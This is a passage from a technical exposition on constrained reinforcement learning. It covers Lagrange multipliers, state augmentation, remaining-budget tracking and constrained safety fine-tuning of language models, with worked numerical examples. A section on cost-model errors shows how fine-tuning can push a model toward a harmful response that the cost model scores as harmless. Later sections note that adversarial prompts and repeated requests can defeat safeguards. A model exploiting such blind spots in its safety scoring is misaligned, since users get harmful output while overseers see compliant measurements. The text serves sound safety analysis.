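Still, state augmentation gives a stronger guarantee than a mixture policy in one respect. Every robot meets the budget over time, whereas under a mixture some robots may exceed it for as long as they operate. In the monitoring problem, every long run with state augmentation therefore divides its time between the two regions.

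### The multiplier as memory

Suppose the agent in the running example updates λ after every step, with η = 0.1 and λ_0 = 0. Its steps during deployment then follow the same sequence as the rounds of dual descent. The first 15 steps are "fast", as are three in every ten after that.

As long as the floor at zero never applies, the update adds up to

λ_n = λ_0 + η × (total cost after n steps − 0.3n).

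The multiplier is thus a running record of how far the agent has exceeded the constraint's limit. When the excess grows, the agent switches to "slow", which reduces it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as memory, which explains how a policy that is deterministic for each λ can produce a mix of actions that no deterministic stationary policy achieves.

But the agent never fully makes up for its early overspending. If λ starts at 0 and has to stay near 1, the total overspending stays near 1/η, or 10 units of cost. This matters less as the run gets longer. Starting at λ_0 = 1 removes the early overspending, as the following table shows.

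| Steps | "Fast" steps from λ_0 = 0 | Average cost | "Fast" steps from λ_0 = 1 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 310 | 0.31 | 300 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 3,010 | 0.301 | 3,000 | 0.30 |

Starting from λ_0 = 1, the total cost after n steps never exceeds 0.3n by more than 0.7. The total cost of the optimal stationary policy, which chooses "fast" at random with probability 0.3, varies much more, with a standard deviation of about 14.5 after 1,000 steps. Starting from λ_0 = 1.07 instead keeps the total within 0.3n at every step in this example, because λ never rises above its starting value.

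A smaller step size improves the bound on reward but increases the constraint violation caused by a poor initial multiplier. With η = 0.01 and λ_0 = 0, the agent chooses "fast" 143 times before its first "slow" step and stays about 100 units over budget.

The floor at zero limits how much credit the agent gets for past caution. Suppose the agent can only choose "slow" for its first 1,000 steps because it has no work to do. Its unused budget grows to 300 units, but λ stays at zero. When "fast" becomes available, the agent uses it for 15 steps and then returns to its usual pattern. Without the floor, λ would have fallen to −30, and the agent would then choose "fast" more than 440 times in a row.

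### Experiments

The monitoring run in which the policy for R1 switched at rollout 989 tested this method. With η = 0.5 and ten-step rollouts, each step R1 fell behind its required third of the time added 0.05 to its multiplier, so a multiplier near 1 means R1 is about 20 steps behind. Over 1,000 rollouts, 20 steps is only 0.2% of the agent's time, so the average looks exact even though no ten-step rollout can spend exactly a third of its time in R1.

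In a second experiment, the policy has to be learned. The agent moves around a square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the policy with a policy-gradient method for a million iterations, using 20-step rollouts. With the multiplier for the first region set to 5 and the others to zero, the policy heads for that region from anywhere in the square. When two multipliers are high, it heads for either of the corresponding regions.

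They then ran the agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers after every step with η = 0.01. All 100 runs met all four requirements, and the average shares of time were well above the targets.

This is good evidence that one network can learn useful behavior for many combinations of four multipliers. It is little evidence of how well the method maximizes reward, because the agent had no reward beyond meeting the requirements. The optimal multipliers are then all zero, which gives every policy the same Lagrangian value, and the multipliers only keep track of which regions the agent has visited too little. The four targets also add up to only half of the agent's time. A harder test would make the agent give up reward to meet each requirement and compare the result with the best feasible policy.

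### Short tasks and costs that cannot be undone

If a task lasts only 20 steps and λ starts at zero each time, the agent in the running example has an average cost of 0.8 in every task. Carrying λ over between tasks corrects the average over many tasks, since the excess cost then occurs only once, but the first task still goes far over budget. Discounting has an effect similar to that of short tasks because it gives the early steps more weight. With γ = 0.99 and λ_0 = 0, the discounted cost is about 0.4, however long the run.

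The multiplier also reacts only after the agent has incurred a cost. This delay is fine for energy use, where low use in one hour can offset high use in another, but not for collisions. Even when the multiplier starts at λ_0 = 1, hard violation grows by 0.21 per step, as it did during dual descent.

The agent needs to measure its costs for as long as it operates. Random measurement errors average out, but systematic ones do not. If a sensor records a cost of 0.8 for each "fast" step instead of 1, the agent chooses "fast" 37.5% of the time and its true average cost is 0.375. But continued measurement also lets the agent correct for changes after training. If the cost of a "fast" step rises to 1.5 and the sensor detects this, the agent reduces its share of "fast" steps to 20% and keeps its average cost at 0.3. A stationary policy with x = 0.3 would have an average cost of 0.45.

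### Errors in the learned policy

The theorem assumes exact maximizers, but a neural network only approximates them. *State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks* (NaderiAlizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro, 2022) extends the theorem to policies whose decisions differ from the maximizers' by at most ε on average over the multipliers used in training. The constraints still hold with probability one, and the additional loss of reward is at most Mε, where M measures how strongly decisions affect performance.

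In the running example, many errors do little harm. If the network switches from "fast" to "slow" at λ = 1.2 instead of 1, the multiplier settles around 1.2 and the agent still chooses "fast" 30% of the time, but it overspends by 12 units at the start instead of 10. If the network changes gradually from one action to the other, small multiplier steps can bring the policy close to x = 0.3 and keep it there, as with an entropy bonus.

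A training range that is too narrow causes a more serious error. Suppose the designer draws training multipliers only from the range 0 to 0.9, where "fast" is always best. In use, λ soon passes 0.9, and the network has never been trained on values where "slow" is best. If it keeps choosing "fast", λ grows forever and the agent never returns to its budget. The training range must therefore extend beyond λ*, which the designer does not know in advance. Slater's condition gives an upper limit on λ* if the designer knows a safe policy and its margin.

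The average error over the training range can also be small even if the error is large at the few multipliers the agent uses most. The agent in the running example spends nearly all of its time with λ between 0.97 and 1.07, which is about 1% of the range from 0 to 10.

### Tracking the remaining budget instead

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) argues that a policy does not need the multiplier, because the agent can track its accumulated cost directly. It also says that the multiplier is not an intuitive indicator of risk during an episode, and that it is unclear whether the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trains a policy that satisfies the constraint with probability one.

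Their alternative gives the policy the remaining budget z. If the total discounted cost of an episode must not exceed b, then

z_0 = b and z_{t+1} = (z_t − c(s_t,a_t))/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of next-step costs, which count less than current costs. Once z is negative, a large penalty replaces the reward at every step. Costs cannot be negative here, so an agent that has exceeded its budget can never get back within it.

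The result is an ordinary MDP with a Bellman equation, which any standard algorithm can try to solve. As the penalty grows, the MDP's optimal value converges to the optimal value under an infinite penalty. A policy that solves the infinite-penalty problem without incurring the penalty is optimal among policies that stay within the budget with probability one.

Requiring an agent to stay within budget with probability one is stricter than a CMDP's constraint, which limits only the expected cost. Suppose an action earns 1 and has a cost of 4 with probability one half and no cost otherwise. With a total budget of 3, an agent in a CMDP can take the action once, because its expected cost is 2. An agent that must stay within budget with probability one can never take it. Sootla and colleagues apply the probability-one requirement to the total cost of every episode, while Calvo-Fullana and colleagues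 apply it to the average cost of a run that never ends. An agent could therefore satisfy the second guarantee and still exceed the budget in its first thousand steps.

The objection that the multiplier is unnecessary is less convincing. In an undiscounted episode of N steps with a total budget of dN, the budget left after n steps is

d(N − n) − (λ_n − λ_0)/η,

as long as the floor at zero has not applied and the agent updates λ after every step. An agent that knows the time can compute either quantity from the other. The important difference is in training. The agent of Sootla and colleagues experiences a shrinking budget and learns to plan for it, whereas a state-augmented policy learns the best response to each multiplier as if it would never change.

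Their doubt about trained policies is partly answered by the theorem of NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues, which allows for approximation errors. But that theorem also concerns the long run, so it does not help with a single episode.

Sootla and colleagues tested their method with five seeds and 100 episodes per seed. On a pendulum swing-up task, all episodes stayed within the budget under three learning algorithms. The baselines, which included ordinary Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization (CPO), exceeded it in some episodes. On a double pendulum, the baselines met the budget on average by using much of it from some starting positions and little from others.

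On a robot arm task with a budget of 10, CPO had an average cost of 9.95, but one episode in ten cost more than 11.69. With the remaining budget as an input, the average was 4.51 and 99% of episodes cost at most 9.12, while the task score was within 1% of CPO's. On the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes still exceeded the budget, and the average task score was lower than the baselines'. Sootla and colleagues did not compare their method with state augmentation by the multiplier, so their experiments do not show which input is better.

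They also acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training and that they have not addressed problems with several constraints. Each additional constraint adds an input and makes the penalty harder to choose.

### Many constraints in wireless networks

State augmentation by the multiplier has mostly been applied to communication networks, where each user can have its own constraint. NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues consider pairs of transmitters and receivers that share a channel. The controller sets each transmitter's power to maximize the total data rate, while every receiver must get a minimum rate on average. More power for one pair means more interference for its neighbors, so two nearby pairs may both reach their minimum only by taking turns. The multipliers can make them take turns, because when a receiver falls behind, its multiplier rises until the policy gives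 it priority.

Without state augmentation, the controller would have to solve a new optimization problem in every epoch, each depending on future channel conditions. With it, a trained policy needs only the current conditions and multipliers. NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues use a graph neural network, which computes each transmitter's power from its connections to the others and can therefore handle networks of different sizes. They report much better rates than the baselines for the worst-served users, with a slightly lower average rate. *A State-Augmented Approach for Learning Optimal Resource Management Decisions in Wireless Networks* (Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports a better trade-off between the mean, the minimum and the 5th-percentile rate.

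With m constraints, the bound on lost reward becomes mηB²/2, apart from the approximation error. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues leave out the factor m because they apply the limit B for a single constraint to the whole vector of violations, whose length can be up to √m times as large. To keep the same bound with 50 users, a designer has to make η 50 times smaller. If the multipliers start at zero, they take about 50 times as long to reach useful values, and some users may get too little service in the meantime.

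Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*, address this by predicting good starting values for the multipliers. After training the policy, they run it with changing multipliers on each wireless network in the training set and record the average of each multiplier. They then train a second graph neural network to predict these averages from the wireless network's layout. On a new wireless network, the controller starts from the predicted values and updates the multipliers as usual.

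Their analysis shows why the start matters. After K updates, the dual function at the expected average multiplier is above its minimum by at most

ηS²/2 + (distance of λ_0 from λ*)²/(2ηK),

where S² bounds the mean squared length of the vector of violations. A small η reduces the first term but inflates the second, unless λ_0 is close to λ*.

Uslu and colleagues also change how training selects multipliers. Covering ten values for each of 50 users would take 10⁵⁰ combinations, most of which never occur in use. Instead, they regularly run the partly trained policy with changing multipliers, store the values that arise, and train on those. This concentrates training on the multipliers for which the policy has to be accurate. They define the approximation error over the same kind of trajectories. They report that the complete method reaches feasible, near-optimal allocations faster than state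 augmentation that starts from zero.

Another theorem shows that the multipliers keep returning to a near-optimal region, and that the probability of a large excursion between returns falls exponentially with the excursion's size. The proof assumes that the dual function is smooth and strongly curved around this region. The running example does not meet this condition, because its dual function consists of two straight lines, but its multiplier still stays within 0.07 of λ* after first reaching it.

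### Routing, games and state-dependent multipliers

The same method can choose routes for data packets. *Learning State-Augmented Policies for Information Routing in Communication Networks* (2023) describes a graph neural network that receives the multipliers together with the state of the network. *Opportunistic Routing in Wireless Communications via Learnable State-Augmented Policies* (2025) extends the approach to wireless routing, again to avoid predicting future network states and optimizing anew for each set of multipliers. (Both papers use the term "augmented Lagrangian" for the ordinary Lagrangian of a policy that takes λ as an input, without the quadratic penalty discussed earlier.)

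*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of a solution that changes over time from one agent to several. Each agent has its own reward and cost limits, and its reward and costs depend on what the others do. For the current multiplier, the agents solve a game whose rewards are reduced by the multiplier-weighted costs, simulate the resulting costs over a fixed number of steps, and update the multiplier, which defines the next game. The sequence of solutions forms a Nash equilibrium of the constrained game, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behavior.

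The multiplier network of Zhang and colleagues (2026) computes the multiplier from the agent's current state, whereas state augmentation adds the multiplier to the state and updates it using the costs incurred so far. A multiplier that is high near an obstacle can help the agent avoid a collision, while one that tracks past costs can keep the long-run average cost within its limit.

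## What the failure means for agents that are put into use

Most designers stop updating the multiplier when training ends and deploy the final policy. But Lu and colleagues stress that the guarantee for ordinary primal-dual training covers only a mixture of policies. If the final policy is over budget when training stops, nothing corrects it afterwards.

### Four promises about one budget

A deployer who says that an agent meets its budget can mean at least four things, and different training methods support them.

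| What the deployer promises | Training that supports it | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| This policy's expected cost is within the budget | Augmented Lagrangians, or regularized or optimistic updates of both policy and multiplier | Single episodes exceed the budget |
| The expected cost is within the budget on average over a random draw of policies | Dual descent or ordinary primal-dual training, with all policies stored | The agent draws a policy that exceeds the budget for as long as it operates |
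| The average cost of one long run is within the budget | A policy that takes the multiplier as an input, with updates that continue during use | The agent overspends early, or throughout a short task |
| The cost of every episode is within the budget | Training with the remaining budget as an input | The agent earns less, and an imperfectly trained network still exceeds the budget |

Each theorem has its own error terms and conditions, and neural networks rarely satisfy the conditions in full. But when the optimal policy has to randomize, none of these guarantees apply even in theory to the final policy of ordinary primal-dual training.

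If costs cannot be negative, a limit on expected cost also limits how often episodes can have a high cost. By Markov's inequality, if a policy's expected cost is at most d, then at most a fraction d/b of its episodes have a cost of b or more. With a budget of 0.3, for example, up to 30% of episodes can have a cost of 1.

### Constrained fine-tuning of a language model

Language models are a useful test case because, in theory, the optimal multiplier does determine their policy. Developers often fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

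In the terms used so far, the prompt x is the state, the complete response y is the action, and the episode ends after one step. A constrained version adds a cost c(x,y), such as a score for harmfulness, and a budget d for its expected value. The objective usually also contains a penalty for departing from a reference model π_ref, which is typically the model before this stage of training. The developer then has to

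maximize E[r(x,y)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts, and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers on language models write β for τ.) If the reference model chose all responses equally often, this penalty would be the entropy bonus from earlier, up to a constant.

To find the maximizer at a given multiplier, write s(x,y) = r(x,y) − λc(x,y) for the priced reward and define

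π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(s(x,y)/τ) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

s(x,y) = τ ln[π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ ln Z_λ(x).

Substituting this into the Lagrangian of an arbitrary policy π leaves

L(π,λ) = λd + τ E_x[ln Z_λ(x)] − τ KL(π‖π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π_λ and negative for every other policy, so π_λ is the only maximizer. Under Slater's condition, strong duality holds, so every optimal policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. The policy π_λ* is therefore optimal and feasible.

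If "fast" and "slow" in the running example are two possible responses to a single prompt, and the reference model chooses "fast" 80% of the time, then the maximizer has log-odds ln 4 + (1 − λ)/τ. With τ = 0.05, the optimal multiplier is about 1.112, and its only maximizer is x = 0.3. Without the penalty, every x was a maximizer at λ* = 1.

### From alternating updates to a single training run

Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was, to its developers' knowledge, the first method to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a detailed answer to a dangerous question could rank high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. They also labeled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. A cost model trained on these data learned to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless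 ones negative scores.

Dai and colleagues first require every response to have a cost of at most zero, which corresponds to a guarantee for every episode. They consider this hard to ensure with reinforcement learning and limit the expected cost instead. A parameter sets how far below zero the average must be, and they intend it to control the probability of a harmful response.

Limiting the average cost controls the probability of harm only indirectly, because harmless responses have negative costs that can offset the harmful ones. Suppose 80% of responses score −2.5 and 20% score 5. The average is −1, so the model meets a budget of −1 even though one response in five is harmful. Markov's inequality can't bound the probability of harm from this average because it requires nonnegative costs. Assigning a cost of 1 to each harmful response and 0 to the rest would let the budget limit that probability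 directly, but it would not distinguish mild harm from severe harm.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues alternate between updating the language model and updating the multiplier. They applied this procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, collecting new human judgments each time. Evaluators rated the final model considerably more helpful and more harmless than the original. This is evidence that the procedure improves a model, but not that the final model meets a stated budget. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and proposes a high-confidence version. Another method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

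The formula for π_λ suggests a way to avoid alternating updates altogether. Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

D(λ) = λd + τ E_x[ln Z_λ(x)],

and Z_λ(x) is the average of exp(s(x,y)/τ) over the reference model's responses. A developer can therefore estimate the dual function from these responses and find λ* before fine-tuning anything. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do this and then fine-tune the model once at the resulting multiplier.

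The second step is the one that fails in a general CMDP, but the penalty makes it valid here. The penalty also makes the dual function smooth, so gradient descent on the multiplier converges quickly. The developer can reuse the same sample of responses for other budgets and other values of τ.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The constraint set a minimum improvement in average safety score over the reference model, and they tried eight minimums from −1.4 to 5.4. For each one, they estimated the multiplier from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and fine-tuned a model. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly satisfied their constraints.

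This is good evidence that the multiplier can determine the policy when the penalty is strong enough. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the same cost model supplied both the training signal and the measurements. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the responses with the reference model's, and again found that larger multipliers made the models safer but less helpful. They did not test whether a second version of their method satisfies the constraint. That version learns directly from human preferences and has no separate safety model to measure this with.

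### Where recovery from the multiplier weakens

The proof that λ* determines the policy holds for every positive τ. However, as with the entropy bonus, a small τ makes the policy sensitive to errors in the multiplier. A larger τ reduces this sensitivity but lowers reward when the reference model rarely produces the best responses.

Inexact optimization has a similar effect. The formula for the Lagrangian implies that a model whose Lagrangian at λ* is Δ below the maximum has a divergence of exactly Δ/τ from the optimal policy. In the running example, with a shortfall of 0.001, x can rise from 0.30 to about 0.39 when τ = 0.05, and to about 0.61 when τ = 0.005. A shortfall this small would hardly show in the training curve of the Lagrangian.

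The proof also assumes that the model can represent every distribution over responses. Suppose a very limited network could produce only x = 0.1 or x = 0.9 in the running example with τ = 0.05. The two policies have the same Lagrangian at λ ≈ 1.07, so the dual function has a kink there, and one of the maximizers exceeds the budget by 0.6. A language model is far more flexible, but it still shares its weights across prompts, so a change that helps with one prompt can affect others.

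*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) addresses this difference between ideal distributions and trained networks by using the network itself to search for the multiplier. The method alternates between fine-tuning the network to approximately maximize the Lagrangian and updating the multiplier, so the updates use the costs of trained models instead of those of the ideal π_λ. The developer has to fine-tune the model again for each multiplier, and each of these training problems is still non-convex in the weights, so the solution can be poor. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds on lost reward and constraint violation for a related method, but names the same non-convexity as the obstacle to extending these bounds to parameterized policies.

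Errors in the reward and cost models are harder to detect. Huang and colleagues prove that the objective and the constraints are off by at most a constant times the models' errors. However, they measure those errors on the reference model's responses, and fine-tuning makes the language model respond differently from the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives one kind of harmful response once in a thousand times. This response earns 1 more reward than the others and has a true cost of 1, but the cost model scores it 0, like every other response. The cost model's error is only about 0.045 by Huang and colleagues' measure. With τ = 0.1, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the harmful response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the fine-tuned model gives it about 96% of the time. The cost measured by the cost model is still zero. The theorem still holds, but its constant can grow exponentially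 as τ shrinks.

A sample of reference responses may not contain such a response. With 128 responses per prompt, the estimated policy can only redistribute probability among those 128, so its divergence from the reference sample is at most ln 128, or about 4.9. Predictions for a model that moves further away are extrapolations. The repeated rounds in Safe RLHF help because annotators judge new responses from the model in training, and the developer refits the cost model to those judgments.

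### Whether regularized training still oscillates

Fine-tuning a model once at λ* avoids the oscillation of alternating updates but depends on the idealized formula. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) keep the alternating updates but make them optimistic, which means the method first predicts the next policy and multiplier and then uses those predictions for the actual updates. If the model can represent every distribution over responses, the error of the last iterate shrinks by a constant factor with each update.

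Li and colleagues motivate their method with a matrix version of Moskovitz and colleagues' two-player game, in which ordinary simultaneous updates spiral outwards. They conclude that even with the penalty, standard primal-dual methods generally have guarantees only for averages, and their last iterate may not converge.

The example doesn't support this conclusion for the penalized problem. Its game is linear for both players, so nothing damps the oscillation. In the penalized problem, the penalty makes the Lagrangian curved in the policy, which is enough to damp the oscillation if the steps are small, even though the Lagrangian is still linear in the multiplier.

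Li and colleagues' own small test problem makes it possible to check the numbers. It is the running example with a reference model at x = 0.3 and τ = 0.05. Let α be the step size for the policy and κ the step size for the multiplier. Near the saddle point, the error u in the log-odds of "fast" and the error v in the multiplier follow

u ← (1 − ατ)u − αv and v ← v + 0.21κu.

When the errors oscillate, each update multiplies their size by √(1 − ατ + 0.21ακ). They shrink if κ is below τ/0.21, which is about 0.24 here, and grow if it is above. Li and colleagues set both step sizes to 0.6, so under simultaneous updates the errors grow by about 2% per step, which fits the divergence they report. With κ = 0.1 and the same policy step size, the errors shrink by about 0.9% per step.

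The order of the updates also matters. If the multiplier update uses the new policy, the factor becomes √(1 − ατ), or about 0.985, so the errors shrink near the saddle point even with both step sizes at 0.6. Li and colleagues use this order in their general framework for existing methods. Their test therefore shows that optimistic updates work at step sizes where simultaneous updates fail, but not that ordinary updates fail in general.

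Tolerating large steps is still useful because each update of a large language model takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues tested the optimistic method on the same seven-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues used, and deliberately chose step sizes that made ordinary primal-dual training unstable (5 × 10⁻⁵ for the policy and 0.5 for the multiplier). The optimistic method satisfied the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary method ended with worse safety. A developer choosing between the methods would also want to see how ordinary training performs at step sizes where it is stable.

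The experiment also departs from the theory by updating the policy with an ordinary PPO-style method and applying optimism only to the logarithm of the multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues showed that making only the multiplier optimistic does not guarantee convergence in a game without curvature, so any success here may depend on the penalty or on PPO's limits on each update.

For parameterized policies, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighborhood of the optimum. The size of that neighborhood depends on update errors and on a lower bound for the probability of every response. That bound is tiny for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at least one 100-token response must have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The theorem may therefore guarantee little about a real model, even if the method works well.

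### Sampling, repeated requests and different users

A language model's policy includes how it samples responses. Suppose the budget in the running example is 0.7 and training finds the optimum, x = 0.7. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely option, returns "fast" every time and exceeds the budget by 0.3. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds and raises x to about 0.84. With a budget of 0.3, the same settings would make the model more cautious than necessary. Dai and colleagues compare their models' reward and cost under greedy decoding, and these may differ from the reward and cost of the randomized policy that the constraint covers.

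Users can also repeat a request. If a model gives a harmful response to a prompt 30% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one. The expected cost per response is unchanged, but a deployer who wants to keep the harmful information from getting out will probably fail.

The expected cost also depends on who uses the model. Suppose its harm rate is 1% on ordinary prompts and 50% on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. If these adversarial prompts make up 2% of the total, the average harm rate is just under 2%, but it rises to 10.8% if their share grows to 20%, even though the model hasn't changed. A deployer could set a separate budget for each kind of prompt, each with its own multiplier.

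The experiments on language models described here measure responses to test prompts, so they don't show how often oscillation or poor recovery has caused failures in public use. Such a failure would also be hard to identify from outside, because a harmful response could equally come from a faulty cost model, a loose budget or an unusual prompt. Telling these causes apart would require the training records and a test of the exact policy in use.

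### Testing the final policy

The most direct safeguard is to freeze the policy and measure its cost, using the same sampling settings as in deployment. This works whatever training method produced the policy. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the deployer runs n independent episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the expected cost:

average measured cost + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 episodes at 95% confidence, it is about 0.039 above the measured average, and reducing this margin to 0.01 takes about 15,000 episodes. In the running example, a policy at x = 0.3 would usually fail such a test because it leaves no room for the margin. A deployer who wants a policy to pass has to accept slightly less reward.

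Testing for rare harms takes even more data. If none of n test responses is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm is about 3/n, so supporting a claim that this probability is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses with no harmful ones. The responses also need reliable labels. If the cost model from training labels them, the test repeats that model's mistakes, and adding more responses won't reveal those mistakes.

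The bound holds if the test episodes come from the same distribution as the episodes the agent encounters in use. If the users, environment or sampling settings change, the agent needs to be tested again. It also needs a new test after further fine-tuning, even with a constraint, because the policy may shift among policies that score almost equally on the training objective.

### Choosing a checkpoint

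When training oscillates, a developer may save the policy at regular intervals and choose a checkpoint that appears to meet the budget. The choice of policy then doesn't depend on when training stops, but it has the same selection bias as picking stored policies for a small mixture.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, all with a true expected cost of 0.35, and the budget is 0.3. Each episode costs either 0 or 1, and the developer tests each checkpoint on 100 independent episodes. A single checkpoint has about a 17% chance of appearing to meet the budget, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 98%. If the developer chooses the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost, that measured cost is about 0.26 on average, although the checkpoint's true expected cost is still 0.05 over budget.

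Choosing the highest-reward checkpoint among those that appear feasible can make this worse. Policies that use more of the cost budget often earn more reward, so this rule favors an infeasible policy whose cost the test underestimated by chance.

Even with a confidence bound for each checkpoint, testing more checkpoints raises the chance that at least one passes by mistake, unless the developer corrects for their number. If all 20 had a true cost just above the budget and each test had a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance of at least one false pass would be 64%. Reducing the permitted error per test to 0.25%, which is 5% divided by 20, keeps the overall chance to at most 5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, this takes exactly twice as many episodes per checkpoint as the uncorrected test for the same margin. For the 1,750 policies in one of Spoor and colleagues' training runs, the same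 correction would take about 3.5 times as many as the uncorrected test.

It usually takes fewer episodes to choose a checkpoint with one batch and test it with a fresh one. The ordinary bound applies to the fresh episodes because they had no influence on the choice. If the checkpoint fails, though, the developer cannot keep trying others on the same test batch without correcting for the number of attempts, because the test episodes would then be influencing which checkpoint is chosen.

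Even a perfect selection procedure can only choose among the policies that training produced. In the running example, the only policy available after dual descent is "slow".

### Training to a tighter budget

A developer can also train with a tighter budget, d − m, where m is a safety margin. If the training method guarantees that the final policy exceeds its training budget by at most m, that policy meets the original budget d. The margin must be smaller than ξ, the slack of the policy π̄ in Slater's condition, so that some policy still stays strictly under the tighter budget.

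The loss of reward has a simple bound. Mix the optimal policy with π̄, giving π̄ a weight of m/ξ. The mixture has an expected cost of at most d − m and loses at most

(m/ξ)(V_r* − V_r(π̄))

in reward. The best policy for the tighter budget does at least as well. In the running example, a margin of 0.03 costs at most 0.03 in reward, and this is the exact loss. The bound grows quickly when even the most cautious policy is close to the limit.

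*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses such a margin to remove the violation that most primal-dual guarantees allow. Its method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the optimal reward with no constraint violation, while the earlier method it is compared with needs 1/ε⁵. Unlike the earlier method, the new method requires a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. The guarantee covers expected costs, so individual episodes may still exceed the budget.

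Problems with little slack still require many samples. Bai and colleagues cite a lower bound for zero violation that grows like 1/(ξ²ε²), so halving the slack ξ quadruples the number of samples that some problems require, whatever the method.

A tighter budget compensates for bounded errors, but it doesn't recover the right policy when several policies tie at the optimal multiplier. In the running example, dual descent with a budget of 0.27 still switches between "fast" and "slow", and "fast" exceeds the original budget by 0.7, which is more than any permissible margin can cover. The developer therefore has to combine the margin with a method whose last policy converges, and then test that policy, since the theoretical error bound may not hold for a neural network.

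### Keeping the multiplier active in a language model

State augmentation could in principle keep a language model's average cost within budget over time. Judging by the formula for π_λ, a developer could also change the multiplier without retraining, by adjusting response probabilities during generation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a method that keeps the model's weights fixed and trades off reward against cost during generation.

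Finding the right multiplier for each request is a separate problem. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also relies on the unique policy at λ*, but notes that solving for λ* iteratively takes too much computation to do while the model is responding. Carrying the multiplier over from one request to the next, and updating it along the way, would avoid this calculation. The deployer would have to score every response during use, because any agent that keeps updating its multiplier needs ongoing measurements of its constraint costs.

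A shared multiplier would also make users affect one another. If the model gives several harmful responses, the multiplier rises and the model becomes more cautious with everyone, including people with harmless requests. Separate multipliers would prevent this, but each new user could receive harmful responses before their multiplier adjusts. Starting from a high multiplier reduces that risk but leads to more refusals.

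For harms that can't be undone by acting cautiously later, the deployer can check each response before sending it and replace any whose cost score is too high. This limits the cost of every response, as far as the cost model can measure it, without relying on other responses to bring down the average. The check adds computation and delay, and it can block harmless answers.
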